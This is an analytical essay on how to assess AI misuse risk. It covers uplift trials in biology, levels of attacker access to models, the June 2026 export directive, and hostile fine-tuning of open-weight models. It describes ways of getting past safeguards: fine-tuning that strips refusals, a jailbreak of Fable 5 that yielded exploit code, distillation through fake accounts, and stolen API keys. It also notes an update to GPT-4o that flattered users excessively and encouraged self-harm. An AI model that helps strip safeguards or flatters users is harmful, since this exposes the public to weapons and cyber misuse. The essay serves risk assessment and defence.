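Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* states its conclusion as "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means more than about 2.6-fold. It would be a stretch to conclude from this that models gave novices no help, and a bigger stretch to apply the finding to someone who has to find a laboratory and buy the materials, since the trial supplied both.

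### Why written and laboratory tests disagree

When the trial began, models were already beating most specialists on written tests. One of the trial's researchers recalls in a note published by METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models can also help novices on written tests. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, found that novices' accuracy on written and coding problems rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with several mid-2025 models.

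The study's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and their ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of the chances. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, or 12 percentage points. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

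The written result and the laboratory result can both be true of the same sort of person. In a written test, an expert has already phrased the question, and a novice can paste it into the model. A novice at the bench may have only a flask of dying cells, and has to notice the problem, describe it and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suspect that many novices lack the background to do this.

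Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than on a written test. Graders mark written problems separately, so a wrong answer loses one mark, whereas choosing the wrong material on Monday can spoil a participant's work for the whole week. Some of what a novice needs is also easier to show than to write. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

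The baseline also accounts for some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found uplift on all but one of their eight benchmarks. The exception was a long virology design task, on which novices with models scored 0.53 and those without scored 0.58. Both groups had received the published paper that described the key method. Model refusals and an error in the instructions make this result harder to interpret, but it suggests that some of the uplift on other tasks came from models helping novices find the right source. An attacker who already has the right paper would then gain less than the overall figures imply.

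Novices also don't get as much out of the models as they could. On one molecular biology benchmark, novices with models scored 0.25, while a model working alone scored 0.49. In the laboratory, people who used the models more did no better in the cell-growing task. Skill with AI is therefore part of the actor's profile. A trial like Active Site's, which gave participants four hours' training, may understate what a practised user with no more knowledge of biology could do.

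### What the transcripts changed

Active Site's result left two explanations open. The novices may have lacked the manual skill for the work, in which case a better chatbot might not help much, or the models may have given them bad advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes an attempt by SecureBio and RAND to distinguish between these explanations using the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

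The DNA assembly task began on a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, and the right way to join them, before starting any bench work. Of the 77 participants with access to models, 60 requested materials, and the original study coded 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to make the right product, which made it look as if the other 44 had failed at the bench work.

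But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 whose design could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part may be as high as 41%, compared with the 21% the original coding implied.

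Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models were also much worse at handling poorly written prompts, which matters a lot for novices. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had started from a workable design and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That is probably too high, since people who chose the wrong DNA may also have been weaker at lab work. The estimate also covers only one of the three core tasks.

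The reanalysis doesn't change who finished, so the null result still stands as a measurement, but it may not apply to later models. It might have if poor manual skill had been the whole problem. If bad advice from the models was a large part of it, the finding applies only to the models of mid-2025 and can't support a claim about a model released in late 2026. Better answers from newer models are a good reason to expect more uplift, but only another laboratory trial could show how much.

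Even a much larger effect wouldn't raise risk by the same factor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

### People who already know biology

The evidence about skilled users is newer and much less controlled. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share one set of weights, experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios. They generally used an earlier helpful-only version with web search and research tools. Each expert rated the uplift on a scale from 0 (no more than textbooks or a simple web search would give) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a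 world-leading expert).

The biology experts gave a median score of 2, which on Anthropic's scale means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert gave it a 4. The experts rated the scenarios as largely feasible, but those ratings reflect the expert's own knowledge as well as the model's help. When Anthropic's own STEM fellows tried a similar exercise, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. Reviewers also found errors that a knowledgeable user was more likely to catch, including invented yield and dose figures.

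These ratings don't measure uplift, because no comparable group worked without the model. An expert has to imagine how the work would have gone without it, and the chemistry panel's scores show how differently experts can judge the same model. The ratings can support a claim such as "experts thought the model saved them time", but not an estimate of how many percentage points the model adds to a skilled team's chance of success.

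In its other exercise, Anthropic tested whether a model could make up for missing specialist training. Five biologists with doctorates were each paired with a language model expert and spent 16 hours on a plan to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

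This exercise comes closer to testing what matters for a resourceful group, whether it can do without a scarce specialist. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show that the model closed the gap between generalists and specialists. The generalists might have done nearly as well without it, since the task was unfamiliar to everyone. Five teams is also a very small sample. Each team had an expert assigned to operate the model, so the results apply better to a biologist working with a skilled AI user than to a biologist working alone.

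Anthropic ran similar exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2 in the autumn, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario thought the task impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best came from a team of bacteriophage experts.

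It is hard to estimate the risk from saving someone a lot of time on a plan that probably won't work. The time saved might matter a great deal to a group that can repair the plan, but very little to other groups. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's higher biological threshold, but complains that nobody has said what score would have crossed it, and doubts that this kind of exercise will give warning before a model crosses it.

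The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports a better-controlled result. In a trial of 33 people, biologists with doctorates who used a model scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully viable. This is decent evidence that a model improves what trained people write, but it does not show whether they would succeed more often in a laboratory.

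The table brings the main studies together, with the strongest claim that each can reasonably support.

| Study | Participants | Model, access and tools | Baseline | Task | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | 15 teams | Public models of summer 2023, which refused some requests, plus internet | Internet | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference in viability (p = 0.64) | These models did not help planning teams enough for a 15-team trial to detect |
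| OpenAI, early 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | GPT-4 (for the experts, a version that refused less) plus internet | Internet | Written answers on stages of an attack | Accuracy up 0.88 points (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10; neither significant | Any gain from GPT-4 was too small for this trial to confirm |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees without bench experience | ChatGPT o1 with deep research, plus internet | Internet, with expert help for both groups when stuck | Three-day experiment with bacteria | First attempt: 3 of 5 against 1 of 5; not significant | Researchers can measure uplift at the bench; its size is unknown |
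| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading mid-2025 models, safety classifiers off, plus internet | Internet without AI | Three core laboratory tasks, 156 hours, laboratory supplied | 5.2% against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Mid-2025 models probably did not multiply novices' completion rate by more than about 2.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 novices on written tasks, 47 on coding tasks | Several mid-2025 models with safeguards, plus internet | Internet without AI | Eight sets of written and coding problems | About 5% to 17%; odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | Models greatly improve novices' answers to expert-written problems |
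| Gupta and colleagues, biological part | 139 people with some biology but no degree in it | Unnamed pre-release model | Search engine | Attack plan for a lone actor with $7,500 | No material uplift under a rule set in advance | The model did not improve such people's plans enough to meet that rule |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 experts | Panel of biology and chemistry experts | Helpful-only version with search and research tools | Experts' own judgement | Develop catastrophic scenarios | Biology median 2 out of 4; no expert gave a 4 | Biology experts thought the model saved them meaningful time |
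| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 teams | 5 biologists with doctorates, each with an AI expert | Helpful-only version with search and research tools | Specialist teams, also with the model | Crop-protection plan, 16 hours | Specialists slightly ahead; graders could not reliably tell them apart | With the model, generalists can come close to specialists on one planning task |
| Mythos 5.2 teams, quoted by Mowshowitz | 16 in each of two scenarios | Mythos 5.2 with tools | Estimates by graders and participants | Research plans, 16 hours | 15 working days to reproduce without the model; none above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | The model speeds up planning; the plans still look hard to carry out |

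### The attackers nobody has tested

Nothing in the table covers a trained group working in its own laboratory for months, and there seems to be no published trial of experienced biologists doing bench work with and without a model. RAND's teams and Anthropic's pairs come nearest to an organised group, but they only wrote plans. State programmes are even harder to study, because a tester can't recruit one and 16 hours with a chatbot is a poor approximation of years of work by an institution with specialists and unpublished data.

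The novice trials can't fill this gap, because uplift doesn't rise or fall steadily with skill. Developers therefore rely on judgement. Anthropic has written that it thinks its earlier model Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". No published measurement gives the size of that uplift or shows which kind of well-resourced actor would get it, though the claim may well be right, and Anthropic has seen more of the model than outsiders have. Trained biologists would be a better stand-in for these actors than novices. A study could have them spend several months on a difficult but harmless project, with only some of them allowed to use the model. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and the model might be out of date by the end.

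Sceptics can make a respectable case from this evidence. The only large laboratory trial found no significant advantage in finishing the work. The clearest positive result comes from problems in the Scale AI study, but novices with models still got these wrong about five times in six, as the critical blog post *Novice Uplift?* stresses. The post also complains that the only task to test dual-use ability directly gave the noisiest results. Amazon's much larger study found no material uplift in biology, and most of the evidence on experts comes from exercises without a control group, run by the company that sells the model. Participants' claims that they couldn't have done a task without AI are weak evidence, since they never tried to do it without AI.

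This evidence is a good answer to the claim that research has shown AI makes biological attacks easy. It is a much weaker basis for writing that a current model gives no meaningful uplift. The laboratory trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, it included no trained participants, and it used models that gave bad advice on a step that newer models handle better. A developer could defensibly write that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase the share of novices who finished a set of laboratory tasks. A statement that its latest model gives no meaningful uplift to states is an opinion, and the developer should label it as one.

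## Stating how the attacker reaches the model

Participants in an uplift trial are given a model, but an attacker has to obtain access, and how they do so affects what the model will answer and whether anyone is monitoring its use. The novices in Active Site's trial used models with the safety classifiers turned off, which an ordinary chat account doesn't allow. The table lists seven levels of access, roughly from most to least developer control.

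| Access level | What the attacker gains | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out chat | Answers from a filtered model, without giving a name | Filter, limit use, patch or withdraw the model; bans are weak |
| Consumer account | Longer use, file uploads, often better models | The same, and also review the account's history and close it |
| API | Automated, high-volume use from the attacker's own software | The same, and also revoke keys; how much it can review depends on the customer's data terms |
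| Fine-tuning service | A copy of the model trained on the attacker's examples | Screen the examples, test and monitor the copy, delete it |
| Vetted access | Fewer blocked requests in an approved field | Check identity and purpose beforehand, monitor, narrow or withdraw access |
| Stolen weights | A private copy with no outside filter or monitoring | Protect the remaining copies and warn the authorities, if it notices the theft |
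| Published weights | The same, without having to steal anything | Almost nothing about copies already downloaded |

The biggest change comes when the weights leave the developer's servers. Until then, as Zhang notes, the developer can update its filters, watch for suspicious patterns, cut off a customer or shut the model down. If the developer fixes a weakness, everyone who uses the hosted model gets the fixed version, but a stolen copy keeps the weakness.

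The rows are not in order of danger. A vetted user may meet fewer refusals than an ordinary API customer, but the developer knows who they are. A determined attacker will try more than one type of access, so a developer that has tested only its chat product should limit its claim to chat.

### Ordinary accounts and APIs

Some chat services, such as ChatGPT, answer people who haven't logged in. The developer can filter those conversations but has little to ban, since the same person can return from another device. If the person has an account, the developer can also examine its history and close it, although opening another may be easy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes operators who use thousands of fake accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The distiller gets its own model with some of the original's abilities, and can release the weights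 without adequate safeguards. The claim "available only through our API" may therefore be true of the original model's weights even when another model already has some of the abilities an attacker wants.

"We monitor API use" can mean several things. For Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it needed the data to investigate jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. With Fable 5.1, it began letting eligible customers opt out of retention until a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is ready. That system keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage, and by default the customer's staff carry out any human review. This arrangement could work well against an outsider who has stolen an employee's login, but it is less reassuring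 if the attacker is the employee who does the reviewing.

### Fine-tuning through the developer's own service

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. When a developer sells this as a service, the customer uploads the examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer uses the resulting copy through the API. The weights never leave the developer's servers, but this access still differs from ordinary API use because the customer is using a new model, not the one the developer tested before release. A model's refusals come from its training, and more training can undo them. It can also add ability, for instance if a laboratory uploads unpublished results. The customer needs little skill with AI, because the developer does the technical work.

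Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured the effect of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. Training on a small set of harmful examples raised the share of harmful test requests that the model answered from about 2% to about 90%. Training on a harmless, widely used set of instructions raised it from under 6% to 31%, so customers could weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

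GPT-3.5 is out of date, and developers have since put more effort into screening what customers upload. But Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would fully comply with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and that newer models seemed more vulnerable. They recommend treating the release of any model that customers can fine-tune as if the company had also released an equally capable model with no safeguards.

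That may be too strict for developers that run separate classifiers on the fine-tuned copies, because the customer's training doesn't change those classifiers, but it is a sensible default for developers that don't. Both studies are about refusals, and neither shows how much the answers would have helped an attacker. A developer that offers fine-tuning should say who may use it, which filters still apply, and how often the copies refuse compared with the original. If it doesn't offer fine-tuning for a model, that is worth stating too, because it removes a row from the table.

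### Vetted access

A hospital's security team and a criminal may type the same request. Vetted-access programmes therefore assess the user as well as the request, and give approved users a model that blocks fewer requests.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not plan to release it generally. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A later expansion added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for general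 release. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on its choice of partners.

In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the top tier of a larger scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access, for organisations only, adds authorised break-in tests and the development of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Up to 75 people per organisation can use it.
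- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Approved users don't get a helpful-only model. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and its classifiers still block some requests.

The checks differ so much between tiers that "vetted users" is almost as vague as "novices". An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their work. A small testing firm without industry accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and one recent piece of evidence, such as a client reference. A lone fraudster would struggle to assemble all of this, but an intelligence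 service with a front company and a year to prepare probably wouldn't. Organisations also attest to their own security controls, including background checks on staff, so part of the vetting depends on the applicant's word.

Anthropic has evidently considered state actors. According to an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to provide access. It also takes more care with applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

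Attackers can steal access from honest users. Until December 15, 2026, Defense Access permits API keys, which work like passwords for programs, as long as they expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random point in its life will work for another three and a half days on average, which is plenty of time to look for flaws in someone's software.

Vetting is harder in biology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives professionals a Mythos model with biological safeguards designed for research and leaves the other safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have agreements with the company, after reviewing, among other things, their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for cyber defenders. According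 to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

A genuine job in cybersecurity is fairly good evidence that someone defends computer networks. Employment is weaker evidence of legitimate intent in biology, where the worrying users in Anthropic's misuse report were working scientists. A developer therefore also has to ask who is funding the work and what it is for.

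If a developer argues that a model is safe because only vetted users can reach it, the argument depends on how good the vetting is. The developer can help readers judge this by describing the checks for each access tier and publishing how many applicants it refused and how many approvals it later withdrew.

### Who could steal the weights

"Available only through our API" describes what a developer sells. As a statement about attackers, it also assumes that none of them can steal the weights, and how plausible that is depends on the attacker. For any one route to the model:

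expected uplift = P(the actor gets that access) × uplift once they have it

Suppose that filtered API access, which anyone can get, adds 0.1 percentage points to a novice's chance of success and 1 point to a state team's, while unfiltered weights would add 2 points and 10 points. (All these figures are invented.) If the novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights and getting them to run, the expected uplift from theft is 0.0002 points, which the developer can ignore. If the state team has a 1 in 5 chance, its expected uplift from theft is 2 points, twice its uplift from the API.

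Google DeepMind remarks that the actors a model would help most with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are unlikely to steal its weights. This is in effect a claim about the product of uplift and the chance of access, namely that the chance is small where the uplift is large. It doesn't extend to states, which have a much better chance of stealing the weights. And if a thief leaked the weights and someone hosted them, the novice in the example would gain 2 points, twenty times the gain from the filtered API.

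A developer can state the assumption in a couple of sentences:

*We assess novices and small criminal groups on the filtered API, because we think it very unlikely that they could steal the weights. We assess state programmes on the unfiltered model, because we cannot rule out that they could.*

The second sentence commits the developer to testing the model without its safeguards, however good they are. It also leaves open where a large criminal group belongs, which the developer should settle.

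### The June 2026 export-control directive

Governments can change who has access to a model, sometimes suddenly. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

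The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. This is a claim about marginal risk, measured against a baseline that includes existing AI. It is a good answer to the charge that this bypass gave attackers something new, but it doesn't address what attackers might have obtained from the model with a better bypass.

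The government lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, made up of over 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covers "deemed export", the legal term for giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

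Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, under the terms of the reversal, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company did not meet these terms.

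The directive sorted users by nationality, which isn't in any of the attacker profiles described earlier and doesn't indicate skill, money or intent. It would have taken the legal right to use the models from a Canadian hospital's security team but not from a hostile American. Sorting by nationality makes more sense if the worry was foreign military and intelligence agencies, as Sobhan says it was for the administration. But those agencies are also among the actors best able to work through an American's account or a front company. A developer can enforce such a rule only if it can tell who its users are. Even the ID checks for vetted individuals wouldn't always establish nationality, because Anthropic accepts a driver's licence.

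Anthropic could comply so quickly because it controlled access to both models. If it had published the weights on June 9, it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded when the directive came three days later.

The same month, at the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and gave the model only to vetted partners. A misuse-risk claim about GPT-5.6 written then would have had to cover only those partners, and would have gone out of date once the public could use the model.

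## Testing open-weight models after hostile fine-tuning

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after learning from outside evaluators that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot roll back gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, in the same way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and reports that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

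Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its external filters and train away its refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They argue that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. A risk claim about an open-weight model has to cover the versions an attacker could make from it, because tests of the published version give only a lower bound on the danger.

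Many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but they can download a version that someone else has stripped of safeguards and republished. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, sorts attackers into ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like an AI developer's. A professional team can modify a model that ordinary users then run, so a claim needs separate profiles for whoever modifies the model and whoever uses it, just as a claim about stolen weights needs separate profiles for the thief and the user. Hardware remains an obstacle for both, since the largest open models need a lot of computing power to run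 and more to fine-tune.

### The gpt-oss study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful answers), the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

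In Zhang's terms, this attacker is S4 for technical sophistication, because they can change a model's weights, and at least F4 for money. The description doesn't specify a time limit, the number of people or a laboratory. It fits the person who modifies the model much better than the person who would use the model to make a weapon. OpenAI assumes the second person is a novice in its threshold for "High" biological capability.

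The training had two parts. In the first, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. In the second, they tried to make it more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text.

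The fine-tuned model was compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, also with three leading open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a helpful-only version of o3.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical biological know-how | 1 point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
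| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
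| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On the long written answers, the published model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned one exceeded the human experts' score of about 20%. The cyber training achieved very little, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker might manage that while searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

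The paper concluded that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, though the paper leaves the overall judgement of risk to the company's wider process.

Two comparisons support this conclusion. The first is with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it should be below the threshold too. That inference is reasonable given the tests, but the threshold is about helping novices, and the tests included no trial with novices. The margin may also have been small. A month earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, which put the threshold somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent.

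Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open rivals, which they did not fine-tune or equip with the same tools. The rivals would probably have scored higher after the same treatment, so the study is more likely to have overstated what gpt-oss added than to have understated it, an error that would count against OpenAI.

The study's other limits bear mainly on the comparison with o3. The training sets were small, the scaffolding was simple, and nobody tried putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. A better-prepared attacker might therefore get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Taking all this into account, OpenAI could have put its claim this way:

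*After further training by a skilled team with a seven-figure computing budget, gpt-oss scores about as well as o3, or worse, on written biology tests. In August 2025 this is at most a little better than the leading open models score without such training. We did not test whether it helps people carry out an attack.*

### How the baseline moves

The date in that wording matters because once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, the next developer could count it as an existing alternative. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so this baseline can rise but rarely falls. Open releases are therefore especially prone to the "boiling frog" effect that Williams and colleagues describe, in which small steps add up to a large change.

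Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test of dangerous ability can't distinguish models whose scores differ by less than 4 points, and that experts consider a score of 50 dangerous.

| Open model | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | – | – |
| Release 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Release 2 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
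| Release 3 | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Release 4 | 52 | 3 | 12 |

All four developers, including the one whose release passed 50, could truthfully report that their model was within noise of the best one already available. Wallace and colleagues, whose own error margins were sometimes several points wide, cautioned that a series of releases could reach High or even critical levels without any clear jump. They recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

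The comparison with o3 gave the study a nearly fixed reference point, but it wouldn't help the developer of a leading open model today. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this open model, released in June 2026, was similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. OpenAI had already applied its High safeguards to an earlier model, GPT-5 Thinking. Z.ai therefore couldn't use a comparison with o3 to rule out High capability in biology, though CAISI's overall measure doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would reach that level, because it covers software, science and mathematics rather than weapons.

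In cybersecurity, the change over a year is easier to see. The fine-tuned gpt-oss of August 2025 completed none of its simulated network attacks without hints, though OpenAI rated four of the five networks as easy. In July 2026, the open-weight developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, at first without its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, reached step 11. The overall change since gpt-oss is substantial, although the two results can't be put on one scale because the networks differ and neither test included active defenders.

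Comparing open models with the best closed ones doesn't solve the problem, because the closed models are improving too. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trail closed models by 4–7 months in cyber ability, down from a gap of 6–10 months through most of 2025. Even if the gap stopped shrinking, open models could keep getting more dangerous while staying behind the frontier.

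This is a weakness in one part of Tse and colleagues' framework. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and only simplified evaluation and self-governance for those well below it. Kimi K3 scored significantly below the best closed models but could still break into a small, weakly defended network once someone gave it a foothold. But they also set fixed "red lines" and ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what is acceptable to release. A developer can do something similar in its own claims by keeping one old open model in the comparison, with its date, and reporting a result against a fixed threshold.

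### What recent releases disclose

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the ten most-downloaded families of open language models released between January and October 2025, taking one family from each organisation. Only the documents for OpenAI's gpt-oss mentioned tests of a deliberately modified model. The other nine families were Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3, Microsoft's Phi-4, LG's EXAONE-Deep, GSAI-ML's LLaDA-8B and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have run such tests without reporting them.

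In July 2026, Thinking Machines published the weights of its first model, Inkling, one of the year's leading releases. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes training versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It reports that the modified versions gave no new uplift and "remained comparable to existing open-weight models". Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which tested it for weapons and cyber abilities.

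Thinking Machines' testing is much better than nothing, but it supports a weaker claim than the gpt-oss study does. The company describes removing refusals, as OpenAI did, but doesn't describe training the model to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI also did. The post contains no scores, training budget or description of an attacker. Its conclusion, that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models, is also relative only to what others had published by July 2026. In the blog post *Inkling* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison found the model card much shorter than those he had come to expect from US labs.

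CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities or safeguards. Z.ai then co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, who call worst-case tests after hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". The framework describes how Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. It doesn't report what those evaluations found, or whether they included fine-tuning.

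Government testers have filled only part of this gap. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and found that it refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to help develop exploits when the request was not framed as malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models CAISI tested, though the biology test did not measure whether the answers were correct. CAISI did not test any version of the model with its safeguards removed, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

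The British institute likewise made no special effort to bring out the full ability of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, and expects it slightly underestimated them. The two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, which TechInformed reports it has since done. Their assessment doesn't include a fine-tuned version either.

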